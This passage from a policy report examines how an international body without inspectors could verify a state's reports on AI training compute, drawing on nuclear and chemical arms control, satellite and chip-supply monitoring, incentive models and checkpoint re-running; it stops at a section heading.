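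Destroying the declared stock revealed little about how much Syria had left out, and a team from the organisation then spent a decade investigating what was missing. It found traces of chemicals that didn't fit Syria's account, and Syria amended its declaration many times. By late 2024 the team had resolved seven of the 26 issues it had raised. After President Bashar al-Assad fell that December, the new government promised to cooperate, and the organisation said that more than a hundred places that Assad hadn't declared might have been involved.

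The convention lets any member with such suspicions demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has demanded a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997.

Accusing another state carries risks. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, the target may retaliate with a demand of its own, and inspectors who arrive after a clean-up may clear a guilty government. Challenge inspections were less necessary in Syria because the OPCW had given its inspectors special powers there in 2013. The right to demand a challenge inspection may deter some cheating even when unused, but nobody can show that from a record with no such inspections. Routine IAEA visits avoid the problem because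 a scheduled inspection doesn't imply an accusation.

### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But an inspector sent to look for a test could also spy.

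Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so compromising on five might not have been enough.

The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. They kept the ban verifiable by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the arms race, and the two countries went on to explode more than a thousand nuclear devices underground.

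### Which nuclear tools carry over to AI

Krawec's paper pairs each of 24 IAEA tools with a possible counterpart for AI and rates how feasible that counterpart would be. She discusses three in detail.

She rates the IAEA's Open Source Information System highest. Twice a day, this database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and tags them by country and facility. Analysts responsible for particular countries then confirm or discard the entries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI from model releases, patents and chip shipments without anyone's permission.

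Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more information than required, such as extra trade data, or report more often. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and Krawec would encourage them to add incidents and detailed test results. The weakness is that companies would choose what to volunteer.

In a hardware inventory, a data centre would confidentially list its chips, servers and cooling systems. She gives these inventories a low rating because no central body has the power to demand them. The rating would therefore rise if states created such a body, even one with no right to send inspectors.

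Such an inventory would still reveal less than a nuclear one. If a host diverts uranium, the remaining stock shrinks, and if it enriches uranium, the material changes in a detectable way. But a data centre can use its chips for a forbidden training run without changing the number of chips it has. Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever rule states adopt, much of the work of verifying it is identifying the models, data and code that the chips ran.

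Inventories, seals and cameras can therefore help show that nobody has removed chips or used those in storage, but not what working chips are computing. There is also no equivalent of nuclear inspectors' swabs to pick up traces of last year's training run. Checking present or past computation takes other tools, many still unproven.

Krawec recommends comparing three kinds of information: what states or companies report, what inspectors or instruments find, and what anyone can learn from open sources. A supervising body with no access to sites would get little or nothing from inspectors or instruments. The IAEA has been nearly in that position with most of Iran's nuclear programme since June 2025. It has satellite images, open sources and findings from decades of earlier inspections, but it still cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is.

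## When does a host state have reason to report truthfully?

Whether a host state has reason to report truthfully depends a great deal on its aims. South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons, opened its records to inspectors, while North Korea, which apparently still wanted such weapons, refused a special inspection. It also depends a great deal on what the host expects to happen if it lies, and outsiders have more influence over that than over its aims.

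### A simple reporting game

Suppose a host can either report everything or conceal a forbidden project. Full reporting leaves it where it was, which counts as zero. Concealment is worth G to the host if nobody finds out. With probability p somebody does find out, and the host then loses the gain and pays a further cost, L. On average:

value of concealment = (1 − p)G − pL

The host does better by reporting truthfully when this value is below zero, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 30, in any units, the threshold is 10/40, or 25 per cent. If L is zero, the threshold rises to 100 per cent. Even a host that was certain of exposure would then lose nothing by reporting falsely, so no value of p makes truthful reporting strictly better. Air sampling raised p for CFC-11, but it would have done little to deter a government that expected no penalty.

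The formula holds only if detection comes early enough to take the gain away. That may not be the case for AI, because a host that has finished training a forbidden model still has the model after it is caught. If the host keeps the gain whether or not it is caught, concealment is worth G − pL, and truthful reporting is better for the host only when p is greater than G/L. With the same figures, the threshold rises from 25 to 33 per cent. If L is smaller than G, even certain detection does not give the host a reason to report truthfully.

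Other governments may have few ways to punish a powerful host for false reports. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) lists the ways a state might respond to a rival's arming: invasion, limited strikes, covert attempts to overthrow the government, sanctions, or building up its own arms. A host with nuclear weapons has little reason to fear invasion, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions. Other governments could impose their own sanctions, but they may depend on the host for trade, chips or military protection.

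A build-up by rivals is a more credible threat, since they don't need the host's permission. If they caught the host cheating, they could speed up their own AI programmes or drop limits they had accepted. But this threat works only if they aren't already going as fast as they can.

Partners can also raise L by giving the host benefits it could later lose, such as investment or a steady supply of chip-making equipment. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, the other side can punish a state for breaking a deal by withdrawing the reward for keeping it.

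The host will also consider whether other governments would impose the penalty. NIPP (2026), a paper from a US think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The paper is a polemic, but the incentive it describes is plausible. If other governments impose the penalty of 30 after only one detection in three, the average penalty per detection falls to 10, and the threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

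### What an alarm is worth

A supervising body without inspectors will mostly see signs that something might be wrong, such as a data centre that uses more electricity than its declared jobs explain. Signs like this often have innocent causes. Suppose that 5 per cent of reports hide a violation, and that the body's checks raise an alarm over 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the honest ones. For every 1,000 reports:

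| | Reports | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a violation | 50 | 30 |
| Honest | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

Only 30 of the 125 alarms are real, so an alarm means a violation 24 per cent of the time. False alarms outnumber real ones because honest reports are much more common than dishonest ones.

An alarm raises the chance of a violation from 5 per cent to 24 per cent, which is a good reason to ask questions. But if the body publicly accused the host after every alarm, it would be wrong about three times in four. A powerful state would deny each accusation, usually truthfully, and a guilty one could issue the same denial. After a few false accusations, the body would struggle to find governments willing to back it against the host. Its officials can foresee this, so they may keep quiet about an alarm even when there is a real violation.

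One remedy is to wait for a second sign. If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first, both checks will raise an alarm over 18 of the 50 violations and between nine and ten of the 950 honest reports. A double alarm then means a violation about 65 per cent of the time. The body now catches only 36 per cent of violations instead of 60, which is still above the 25 per cent threshold in the game. But if other governments punish only half the violations it finds, the average penalty falls to 15, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and a calculating host will conceal.

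The second check may also be less independent than it seems. If both checks rely on electricity readings that the host supplies, the host can fool both with one false reading.

False alarms also weaken the reason to be honest, because an honest host may be penalised anyway. Coe and Vaynman leave them out of their model, but acknowledge in a footnote that deals are harder to sustain when false alarms are more common. In the reporting game, if every alarm brought the full penalty and one honest report in ten set off an alarm, an honest host would lose 3 on average. The threshold would rise from 25 to 32.5 per cent.

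### Silence as bad news

Two economists showed that a seller might disclose everything even if no law required it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can hide any of them but can't misreport them, because the buyer can check them in a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. Grossman (1981) made a similar argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

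Suppose five hosts each have a certified safety score, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and outsiders assume a silent host has the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume 3, so the hosts with 4 and 5 do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the host with 3 publishes as well. The average then drops to 1.5, and the host with 2 publishes. Only the host with 1 is still silent, so outsiders can work out its score.

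In Milgrom's game the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. If host states responded the same way, a supervising body with no inspectors could let them volunteer evidence and assume the worst about anything they withheld.

The argument fails if outsiders can't check the reports. The host with a score of 1 would then claim a 5. The others would have to claim a 5 too, and outsiders would learn nothing from the reports.

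It also breaks down if outsiders don't know which test results the host holds. Suppose that half of all hosts have never run the test, and that outsiders would guess 3 for an untested host. Hosts with scores of 1 and 2 can hide among the untested ones. If they stay silent and the other tested hosts publish, outsiders will put the average silent host at about 2.6. That is higher than the low scorers' real results, so they have no reason to publish. A host can add to this uncertainty by not keeping records, or by not running tests whose results it might dislike.

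Concealed sites are an even harder case. Outsiders can notice that a host hasn't published a safety score, but they can't notice its silence about a fourth data centre they have never heard of. The disclosure argument may help a supervising body obtain known documents about known sites, but it does little to ensure that the host's reports are complete.

A third condition is that disclosure does not harm the host. When it would, silence is ambiguous, because a host that has committed no violation might still be protecting secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption gives hosts a reason to cooperate, but it can also lead to serious mistakes.

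By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that office because it had concealed Iraq's weapons work. But it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated some of the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam feared the inspections would help his enemies reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

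The officials had reason to be suspicious. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But they interpreted its silence as if Saddam had nothing to lose by disclosing.

Stricter penalties for silence don't always increase disclosure, either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if he is caught withholding his estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught go up. A likely reason is that buyers will pay more to a silent seller if they expect compensation. States under sanctions don't compensate whoever believed them, so the result may not apply to a host, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger L always produces more disclosure.

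### When monitoring gives away too much

Coe and Vaynman built a more general theory from the same problem, asking why states so rarely agree to limit arms when arms races are so expensive. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect it, and that the obstacle is how much those inspections would reveal.

In their model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. Each attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A still notices it with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war. This saving, S, is the most that A can offer B for complying, and A can withdraw it if B cheats. D is how much better off B would be if it were armed than if A caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B complies if:

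[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λD − k

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With invented figures of S = 20, D = 100 and k = 2, A needs to notice at least a third of failed attempts if one attempt in ten succeeds, and about 88 per cent of them if one in five succeeds. A host that can develop a dangerous capability quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring than a slow one.

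Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. If monitoring reveals where B's defences are weak, A may prefer attacking to keeping the deal, so B will refuse that much monitoring. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal can satisfy both sides. If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, A and B could always reach a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat.

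Their historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run low. Seeing the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of the Admiralty put it, would have made the French doubt Britain's promise to help defend them.

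In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own plants. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor at the exit could show whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

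It is unclear how much of this the trade-off itself caused. Coe and Vaynman infer its severity partly from what officials said, and officials who want a deal for other reasons may decide that the risks of inspection are tolerable. The Soviet Union got a new leader in 1985, between the failed missile talks and the successful ones, and Vaynman argues in a later book that political changes at home, including new leaders, can make arms control possible. The Iraqi case is stronger evidence, because Saddam's officials were recorded in meetings with him discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

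### Model weights and other secrets

An inspector who could read an AI model's weights to confirm which model the host had trained could also copy them, whereas an inspector who looks at a missile can't carry it away. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, openness hurts the host only if conflict follows. But a host whose weights leak loses much of its advantage at once, even if relations stay friendly.

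Other facts about an AI programme are less dangerous to share but still sensitive. The location of a data centre is useful to a saboteur or a bomber. Training code and data can save a competitor months of work. A chip count might embarrass a host that has fewer chips than its rivals think, much as an inspection of Britain's stores would have embarrassed Britain.

Reports can reveal secrets too, though they reveal less than inspections do. Coe and Vaynman treat voluntary reporting as a form of openness because readers may infer things the host did not mean to reveal. A rival might use a few years of chip numbers and electricity use to estimate when the host's next large model will be ready. Daley warns that better AI tools for analysing such data will make it easier to detect cheating and infer secrets.

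A neutral monitor could in principle avoid the problem by inspecting everything and announcing only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman doubt this works in practice unless both sides trust the monitor to report what it finds and to keep out spies, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. There may also be technical ways for a host to prove a claim about a model without handing over the weights.

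### A host that believes it leads

A large enough lead in AI might be decisive and permanent. If a host believes it has such a lead, G in the reporting game is enormous. With G at 1,000 and L still at 30, the host does better by reporting truthfully only if the chance of detection is above 97 per cent. Its decision depends on what it believes about its lead, even if that belief is wrong.

A country that leads in AI might be happy to tell the world that it is ahead. It has much less reason to say by how much, or when it will start its next training run, because rivals could use that information to speed up their own work, steal the model or attack. Daley thinks the United States and China could plausibly agree to declare their largest training runs in advance if neither expects a small lead to last and both fear the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. A country that expected a lasting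 monopoly would have no incentive to join such an agreement.

Both countries would report under that agreement, so each would receive warnings in return for its own. If an international body supervises a single host, the host gets no reports from a rival. Other governments would have to reward it in some other way, and a host that is far ahead may want little that they can offer.

### Who inspected under past agreements

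States have sometimes accepted intrusive monitoring despite these problems. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements that shows whom those states allowed to monitor them. In April 2026, more than 20 teams worked with the data in the centre's two-day online research sprint on arms control and AI, according to its *AMC Data* page.

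*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classified 99 verification provisions from 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two states, the two sides inspected each other under 58 of 61 provisions. In agreements with more members, about 53 per cent of provisions relied on members to inspect one another, 26 per cent on a body created by the treaty, and 21 per cent on an existing outside body.

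When two rivals inspect each other, each gains access in return for granting it. *Trust but Quantify*, a sprint project by Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), scored agreements out of 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The paper concludes that political symmetry explains the highest scores better than the danger of the weapons does. The team chose the weights behind the scores, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large and fits the verification each treaty provides. A body that supervises one host state would lack this symmetry.

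These are quick analyses of treaty texts, and they don't measure whether inspections took place or whether states told the truth. They also count each provision separately, which gives the detailed agreements between Washington and Moscow a lot of weight. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), by another sprint team, gives 33 instead of 31 as the number of treaties behind the same 99 provisions.

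The sample also leaves out agreements without verification, which most resemble supervision by report. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Others had "demonstrated compliance", the paper's term for states reporting on themselves without anyone verifying the reports.

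Challenge inspections follow a suspicion, so they can involve accusing a powerful state. International bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 provisions for these inspections in Chennery and colleagues' sample, though for only about a fifth of all the provisions. Treaty-makers may have wanted someone other than a rival to do this awkward work. But a state usually still has to request the inspection, and Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states tend not to ask when the suspect has a great power behind it.

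Under one proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. At the error rates in the earlier example, about three in four of these inspections would be of innocent hosts. A host might tolerate these false alarms if the inspections were as routine as the IAEA's. A body with no inspectors could have the same kind of trigger send the host a list of questions. A false alarm would then be even less of a burden on the host, but the body would be relying on the host's own answers.

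## What can outsiders see of an AI programme without the host's consent?

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first few nuclear arms treaties without inspectors, using national technical means such as satellites and radar, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Outsiders can also observe parts of an AI programme, and some of this work no longer requires a government. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a public database of AI data centres from commercial satellite images, permits and company statements, as described in its *Methodology*.

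### Images from above

Epoch looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the best guide to size, because a data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat that it has to remove. Analysts count the units, measure the fans and work out how much heat such equipment can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

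Satellite images can also contradict a company's account of its progress. In April 2025 the Emirati firm Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared this claim with an image taken less than three weeks earlier, in which the foundations were unfinished. The steel frame didn't seem to be nearing completion until August. The image was a good reason to question the company, but it didn't prove that Khazna had lied, because the firm may have meant something else by "steel structures".

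Checking a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch usually hears of a data centre through the news, company announcements or other databases, then looks for it in satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, even very large data centres may be too generic to pick out without a prior lead. Some also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard building, for example, can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

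Infrared cameras might help outsiders find concealed data centres, because heat is hard to mask. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls them particularly promising for this, but the evidence is still thin, and the Federation of American Scientists lists heat imaging as a subject for future research. In March 2026 a British company, SatVu, launched a heat-sensing satellite that can distinguish objects about 3.5 metres across, which is probably enough to show warm roofs and chillers. A heat image could at least suggest whether a finished building is running, which an ordinary photograph rarely does.

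Smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Their figure rests on one test of an image-reading program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Hidden sites matter more if distributed training lets several modest ones work on one model.

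### Power and construction records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but an AI data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock. An electricity company would notice a 10 MW customer like that, but couldn't tell from the load alone that it was an AI site, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have flat loads too. US officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

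Outsiders may not get power-grid data at all. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a foreign government might have to obtain it by espionage. With that data, the government could use a site's energy consumption to estimate a rough maximum for the computing done there, though probably only well enough to catch large violations.

Construction permits are more detailed. In the United States, developers normally need an air-quality permit for a data centre's diesel generators, and many local governments publish the applications online. These can include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The capacity of the backup generators often matches the site's peak power demand, although Epoch AI finds this is less and less true of the largest sites. A permit describes a plan, which the developer may later change.

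The Federation of American Scientists shows how much outsiders can learn by combining such records. In Memphis, the local utility published how much power it was supplying to Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and how much more xAI had requested. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

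But that happened in a country with public permits, open airspace and a utility that shared information freely. A host that wanted to conceal a programme could classify the permits, close the airspace and bar the utility from disclosing anything. It couldn't stop satellites passing overhead, so a foreign agency would still have images, but fewer documents to check them against.

### Chip sales and customs data

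AI chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with access to these companies' sales records could count much of what a host had bought.

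Customs data can show where AI chips went. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a surge in chip imports to a region, far beyond what its declared data centres need. Banks could also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Customs records miss chips that the host makes itself, and a buyer can use shell companies to disguise who is paying. An import surge could also have an innocent explanation, such as stockpiling before new export controls.

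Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the chips still without a named owner and leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough ceiling on the number of chips that could be hidden worldwide, and most of them may be in ordinary data centres. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are, because a large cloud company may spread its chips over many countries and rent them to customers in others.

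If a host makes its own chips, outsiders can estimate its output from a component in short supply. Epoch AI did this for the Chinese company Huawei, whose production depends on fast memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A limit like this is useful because it holds even if outsiders have badly underestimated the smuggling.

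### Working out what one site could do

As an illustration, suppose that satellite images suggest a site with 100 MW of power for its computing equipment. Each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs 1.4 kW:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform:

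71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Now suppose the estimate of 71,000 chips is exactly right but the host declares only 64,000, leaving out about 10 per cent. If outsiders know their estimate could be wrong by 20 per cent either way, they can say only that the site holds between 57,000 and 86,000 chips, and the false declaration falls well within that range.

The 7,000 or so missing chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 90 days. That is more than five times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model released in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes banning new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit the missing chips would pass in about four days.

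Errors in the estimates for different sites can partly cancel out. If a host had 25 sites of equal size and each estimate was typically off by 20 per cent, independently of the others, the total would typically be off by about 4 per cent (20 divided by the square root of 25). The host would then find it hard to hide an omission of 10 per cent. But the errors won't be independent if analysts make the same wrong assumption about every site, for example about which chips a company uses.

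Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing and computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. At 1.4 kW per H100, the same power would supply about 121,000 of them. Epoch's figure is lower because it believes the site uses Huawei's own chips, which do less computing for the same power. An analyst who worked from the power figure and wrongly assumed H100s would overestimate the site's capacity by about half, and would repeat the mistake at every similar site.

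### How accurate are the published estimates?

In 2025, Epoch AI's *introducing the frontier data centers hub* claimed that Epoch could estimate a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". In its later documentation, where Epoch had another source, such as a chip count, its cooling method gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the other value. This isn't an independent test, because Epoch had already adjusted the method using the same data. It obtained the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its estimates for both were nearly perfect.

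Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. For the 100 MW site, that gives a range of 71 to 140 MW, or 51,000 to 100,000 chips, so the 20 per cent error in the illustration understated the outsiders' likely error. Based on cooling equipment specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, though Epoch hasn't seen any that large in practice. For Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300 MW, the Federation of American Scientists quotes a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW from Epoch's calculations.

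Estimates improve when several sources cover the same site. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, which put each building's total power between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. A secretive host would leave analysts with fewer sources, so figures based largely on American sites may overstate how well the method would work in such a country.

A bigger weakness is that many sites are missing from the database. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States. Still, a supervising body would find the database more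 useful for checking what a host had declared than for finding what it had left out.

### What the chips are doing

Outsiders can use data on power, cooling and chip sales to estimate limits on how much computing a host can do, but these data rarely show what the computing is for. The 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the illustration could be used to train one very large model or a hundred small ones, or to answer customers' questions. Epoch often can't even find out which company is using a data centre, because AI companies rent capacity under secret agreements. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power consumption if a state were trying to disguise that work, even with measurements taken at the chip itself.

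Outsiders mostly depend on people to learn how a host uses its chips. Researchers publish papers, and companies advertise jobs that hint at their plans. A sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. This inference is weaker for AI, because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

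Outsiders could also watch where leading researchers go to work. If several left well-known laboratories for the same obscure institute, that would be worth investigating. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, and only two include such monitoring. Those two come from teams that share members. Nobody has shown how well it would work.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants, so they might discover a forbidden training run that satellites could not identify. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. Baker and colleagues think intelligence could help verify every part of an agreement, including whether declared work is described truthfully and whether there are hidden sites. They also warn that its effectiveness is unclear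 and that other countries would find it hard to confirm.

### Whistleblowers

An insider can explain what a project is for, as Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues take their model from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million.

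Those three had the US government on their side. An engineer who told an international body about their own government's secret programme might go to prison as a spy. The League's petitioners at least had an official way to complain, though it went through the government they were accusing. A supervising body could offer rewards and asylum through its member states, but it couldn't protect someone still inside the host's territory.

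The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 95 per cent if 300 people know, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. The true chance may be lower, because a host can also choose people for their loyalty and tell each of them as little as possible. Even fewer people could need to know if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

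### When member states supply the evidence

A supervising body could reproduce much of what Epoch does. The IAEA has its own team of satellite-image analysts, and an up-to-date, high-resolution picture costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. The supervising body would still need member states for intercepted messages, informants and most customs and sales records.

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from many countries work together to locate AI chips, while the United States and China each verify the agreement independently. Those two countries would not have to trust what they were told, but a supervising body with no such agencies of its own would have to decide whether to believe its members.

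The information that reached the supervising body would depend on who was watching the host, and why. A rival has good reason to look for violations and to pass on weak evidence of them, whereas an ally may know more and keep quiet. Countries that make chips or chip-making equipment would have some of the best records, but might withhold them to keep the host as a customer. The body could therefore hear far more about a host with many enemies than about one with many friends, even if both behaved in the same way.

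A member can also mislead the body with accurate information. Suppose it examines ten innocent sites with a method that gives a false alarm one time in ten. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one site will look suspicious. If only one does, and the member reports it without mentioning the nine that looked normal, the evidence will seem stronger than it is. The body should ask how many sites the member examined and what it found at the others.

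Agreement between members may also be weak evidence. Three governments may report the same hidden data centre because all three heard about it from one agency, in which case the body has only one independent source.

Early in 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency was able to check details in them, such as the names of officials, and soon concluded that they were forgeries. Governments often prefer to share only a summary, to protect the people or methods that produced the information. If the United States had done that, the agency could not have checked those details, and might have had to choose between accusing Iraq on American authority and ignoring a warning from a powerful member.

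## How could a host prove its reports without admitting inspectors?

The IAEA could expose the Niger forgeries because it had the documents themselves, but a host won't want to hand over its full AI training records, because they contain the model. A bare summary would give a supervising body nothing to check. Several groups of researchers are trying to develop ways for the body to test the records without reading them.

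### One training run, step by step

Suppose a host declares that it trained a model over 90 days, using a certain program and certain data. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. If the declaration is true, anyone who starts from one checkpoint and repeats the training with the same data should arrive at the next. A supervising body can therefore check a short segment of the run without repeating all of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits this method to Jia and colleagues and its adaptation for regulators to Shavit, who wanted software built into the chips to save the checkpoints.

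The host first commits to its records. It puts each checkpoint, the training program and the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. If anyone changes a single number in the file, the string changes too, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The host sends the strings to the supervising body and keeps the files. It must send them before it knows which segments the body will choose to check, or it could prepare genuine records for those and invent the rest. The commitment stops the host from substituting different records later, but it doesn't show that the records are true, because a host can hash an invented checkpoint as easily as a real one.

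The body then draws segments at random, and the host brings the files for those segments to a small computing cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a possible design in which the supervising body would supply, guard and operate the chips, so that it could trust the results, and the host would control the room around them. The host's guards would watch the operators, search them for storage devices on the way out, and block stray cables and radio signals, perhaps with a metal cage around the room. The chips confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat each segment and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

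The supervising body learns only whether each test was passed or failed. Three hundred results carry at most 300 bits of information, whereas a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion, so even a body that rigged its tests to extract secrets would learn very little. The host may still want to read the tests in advance. Doing so would reassure it about leaks, but it might also learn how to pass the tests while breaking the rules.

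The body would like to buy the chips from a supplier it trusts, but the host's program may run as declared only on the host's type of chip. If the host influenced that chip's design, a hidden feature might make a false segment pass the check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could convert its program to run on other hardware, or that the body could imitate the host's chip in software. An expert they interviewed estimated that imitation would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original run, so it would work only for very small samples. Scher and Thiergart say that computing infrastructure trusted by both sides would be difficult to achieve.

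The hardware design firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot re-running system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system checks a model's answers, which is easier than checking its training. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures.

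### When an honest run doesn't match

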